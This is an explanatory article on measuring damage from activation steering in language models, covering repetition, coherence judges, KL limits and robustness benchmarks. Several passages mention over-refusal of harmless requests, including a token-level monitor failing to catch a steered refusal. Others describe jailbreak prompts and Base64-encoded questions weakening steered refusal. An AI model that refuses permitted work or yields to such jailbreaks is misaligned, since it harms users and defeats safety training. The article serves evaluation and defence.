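Repeated phrases are easy to count. A common measure, Distinct-2, divides the number of different two-word sequences in a text by the total number of two-word sequences. A sentence that never repeats a pair of words scores 1, while "happy happy happy happy" scores one third. Braun and colleagues tested 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters at steering strengths from −5 to 5 and found that Distinct-2 was the measure of text quality most sensitive to moderate steering.

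In these experiments, the models first invented facts that fit the steering direction, such as happy events that weren't in the article they were summarizing. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the steering vector. Quality fell substantially beyond a strength of 2 in either direction, and beyond 1 when the researchers steered toward toxicity, which the models' safety training had discouraged. A developer who waits for repetition may therefore miss the invented facts, because detecting them requires checking the answer against its source.

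A check for the target behavior alone can miss repetition. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models from English to Chinese. Strong steering in later layers made the output repetitive even when it was still in Chinese.

*Collapse onto a few tokens* means that nearly all the probability goes to a handful of words, whatever the prompt. By the time it is obvious, overshoot has probably gone on for some time. One can look for collapse by giving the model unrelated prompts and checking whether its answers become more alike. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) does this with a measure of similarity in meaning. One should compare the results with those of the unsteered model on the same prompts, because some concentration is normal. For example, a model may begin almost every correct refusal with the same words.

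*Coherence scores from a judge model* catch confused or broken writing that simple counts miss. Macocco and colleagues compared a judge with human raters on 1,188 texts, using a scale from 0 to 2. They gave the same score for fluency on 85% of texts, but for following the prompt on only 69%. For example, a model asked to "explain a belief" might define the word "belief". The judge tended to accept such answers, while people gave them only partial credit. People also disagree with each other. In an earlier test that Yang and colleagues cite in support of their own judge, human ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other and at 0.58 with a judge's ratings.

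A larger human study supports using model judges to find trends. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 7,000 ratings by 190 people of text steered toward six emotions. Text typically became harder to understand above a strength of about 0.15 on the study's scale, and a model's ratings followed much the same trend.

A coherence score cannot replace a test of accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues found that the coherence of individual answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with their correctness. Answers near the bottom of the coherence scale were right 30–35% of the time and those at the top 70–90% of the time, so many coherent answers were wrong.

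These signs can appear gradually. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed quickly when they pushed a model toward unusual behavior, but declined gradually when they pushed it toward common behavior. Amplifying something a model already does is more like pushing it toward common behavior, so a developer who waits for a sudden change may go well past the best strength.

### Why averages hide harm

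An average can stay the same while some answers improve and others get worse. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* reports both changes in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that was steered toward answering from a supplied passage when the passage contradicted what it had memorized. Without steering, the model answered from the passage on 46.7% of 137 test items.

| Strength | Items helped | Items hurt | Net gain | KL divergence |
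|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2% (14 items) | 0% | 14 items | 0.076 |
| 25 | 11.7% (16 items) | 1.5% (2 items) | 14 items | 0.117 |

The average score is 56.9% at both strengths, so only the item-by-item count shows that the higher strength made two correct answers wrong.

Two items are weak evidence of harm, however. A random vector of the same length hurt 2.9% of items at a strength of 25, so some of these changes may be noise. Finding no harm in 137 items is also compatible with a true harm rate of about 2%. The developer of a service that answers a million questions would need a much larger test before calling a strength harmless.

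The researchers set the limit for acceptable side effects at a KL divergence of 0.1, a value taken from earlier work on refusal vectors. They measured the divergence only at the steered token. It crossed the limit between strengths of 20 and 25, so 20 was the largest tested strength that passed. The average score peaked at 58.4% at a strength of 30, where the divergence was 0.170, and fell to 56.2% at 40. Staying within the limit meant about two fewer correct answers out of 137 than at the peak.

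The threshold is a convention, but the measurements closely fit the theory that KL divergence grows with the square of the push's strength. The divergence was 0.019 at a strength of 10, 0.076 at 20 and 0.303 at 40, so it roughly quadrupled with each doubling. Random vectors produced a little more than half as much divergence and no improvement, so a low divergence cannot by itself justify a push.

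At a steering strength of 20, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on MMLU and from 75.4% to 75.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. With 1,000 questions in each test, both changes are within about one standard error. This is evidence that modestly amplifying an existing tendency can cause almost no collateral damage, though a real loss of two points on MMLU is still possible. The tendency also started well below its maximum, so the result does not show that steering is worthwhile when a tendency is already close to its maximum.

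The same audit shows how the choice of test items can distort a sweep. At first, the researchers scored only answers that clearly followed either the passage or the model's memory. Steering changed how many answers were clear, so they scored each steering strength on a slightly different set of items. When they kept all the items they had chosen before steering, one estimated effect changed from 4 points to 16, and a false bump disappeared from the curve.

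### Effective and damaging strengths

Plotting the gain and the damage on the same axis shows the range of strengths that are high enough to work but too low to do damage. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post about Google's Gemma 3 models, calls this range the viable steering window. Claude ran the experiment for the post. It subtracted activations for "hawk" from activations for "owl", used the result to steer the models, and asked them what kind of bird a caracara is (a falcon). One curve showed how often the answer contained "owl" at each strength, and the other showed how much that strength reduced performance on five simple Python questions.

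The window narrowed as the models got larger, and the largest ones became incoherent before they gave the false answer. The same trend appeared in the smaller models on two more questions, about geography and planets.

Braun and colleagues found that larger models tolerated steering better, which seems to conflict with this result. Both can be true if larger models tolerate stronger steering but need much stronger steering before they state a falsehood. The author suggests that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make a false answer unusually hard to induce. Readers objected that the experiment used only the simplest kind of steering, and one recommended steering more layers. The experiment used so few questions that its result justifies further tests but doesn't establish a rule about model size.

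The experiment pushed models toward something they would not otherwise have said. For a behavior the model already shows, the window begins at zero steering strength, because the unsteered model counts as a success. A wide window means only that the model tolerates the push. Whether the push is useful depends on how much the behavior improves inside the window.

### Testing under changed conditions

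A strength that passes every test may still fail when prompts change. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, choose a strength once on separate data, then keep it fixed for three tests:

- The average probability of the desired answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. There are also requirements for accuracy and consistency.
- Accuracy on general benchmarks may fall by no more than 2 points.
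- Under the worst of several changes to the prompt, the probability must stay at 80% or more of its normal steered value.

The minimum gain in the first test helps detect redundant steering. On Llama 2 13B, for instance, contrastive activation addition raised the average probability of refusing from 0.67 to 0.75, which met the required level but not the required gain. A model that starts above 0.85 cannot pass, whatever its final score.

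For refusal, the researchers report results for contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention on four models. No combination of method and model passed the first test, and only one passed the third. Contrastive activation addition passed the second test on all four models, while inference-time intervention passed it on none. The worst result was again well below the average. On Llama 2 13B, inference-time intervention kept 97.6% of its effect on average across the changed prompts, but only 65.3% in the worst case.

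The worst result came from questions encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The probability of refusing dropped to about 0.5, which is what guessing between two answers would give. This may be weak evidence about the effect of steering, because the score does not include the unsteered model's results on the same encoded questions. If the model could not read them, it would have guessed with or without steering.

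Changes in the model's assigned role are more realistic. On Llama 2 7B, a role prompt lowered the score for contrastive activation addition on the hallucination test from 0.78 to 0.67, but on Llama 2 13B, it raised the probability of refusing from 0.75 to 0.86. The benchmark counts such an increase as full retention, but a developer should check whether refusals of harmless requests have increased too.

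The choice of harmful prompts also matters. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) describes steering that reduced over-refusal. The steered models still refused most ordinary harmful requests, but tests combining 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests showed that they consistently became more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A test with only plain requests would have missed the main damage. The same lesson applies to steering that increases refusal.

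### Why the projection is not enough

The projection at the steered layer is a poor way to detect overshoot, because the push itself raises it by a fixed amount whether the answer improves, stays the same or becomes nonsense. Later layers have a similar problem, because each one adds its output to the activation it receives, which still includes the original push.

Measuring the projection just before steering is more useful. Braun and colleagues tried not steering tokens whose projection was already above 1, the average for text with the desired behavior. This reduced the damage to the summaries but also weakened control over them. The projection estimates how much of the behavior is already present, which can help decide whether to steer, but it does not measure the harm steering causes.

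Internal measurements can be misleading about how much steering affects a model's behavior. In FaithSteer-BENCH, Ding and colleagues measured how much steering toward refusal changed Llama 2 13B's activations. When they encoded the questions in Base64, the average size of the change grew from 54.7 to 62.4, and its direction became more consistent from question to question. Yet the steering kept only 65.3% of its effect on the model's answers.

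### Monitoring during generation

Before deployment, a developer can test the model at every steering strength on prompts with known answers and examine the damage. During generation, a monitor has only the current request and the text so far. It can count repeated phrases, track how concentrated the token probabilities are, and compare the steered and unsteered predictions at each token, but it usually cannot determine whether a refused request was harmless or whether a fluent answer is correct.

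Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, use the comparison at each token to weaken steering automatically. Their method, DIRECTER, makes the model pay more attention to its instructions by scaling some of the numbers used in attention, instead of adding a vector. At each token, it works as follows:

1. The model computes its unsteered probabilities.
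2. It computes steered probabilities and finds the new most likely token.
3. The method accepts the steered result if p₀(new top token) ≥ β · p₀(old top token), where p₀ is the unsteered probability and β is a threshold between 0 and 1.
4. Otherwise, it steers half as many layers and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the unsteered result.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the unsteered model gives its most likely token a probability of 60%. Steering can then select only tokens with an unsteered probability of at least 6%. If no other token reaches 6%, steering can't change the choice, so the method does not steer at that step. This also prevents much redundant steering, since one token is already much more likely than the rest at those steps.

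Kang and Kim tested the method on math problems that required a particular answer format. PASTA and SpotLight are earlier methods that also direct the model's attention toward its instructions.

| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| SpotLight | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% |
| Example answers in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |

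All three steering methods got the model to follow the format almost perfectly, but only DIRECTER did so without making the answers worse. Putting example answers in the prompt worked just as well on this test, though DIRECTER did better on the other instruction tests. DIRECTER's checks slowed generation by about 16%.

Comparing the steered and unsteered models one token at a time, including by KL divergence, can miss a needless refusal. Both a helpful answer and a refusal can plausibly start with "I". Once steering has led the model to write "I can't", the unsteered model also assigns a high probability to a refusal, so the two sets of probabilities agree again and the monitor flags nothing. To catch the refusal, a developer could have the unsteered model answer a small sample of real requests from the beginning, then have a person or a judge model compare the two models' complete answers.
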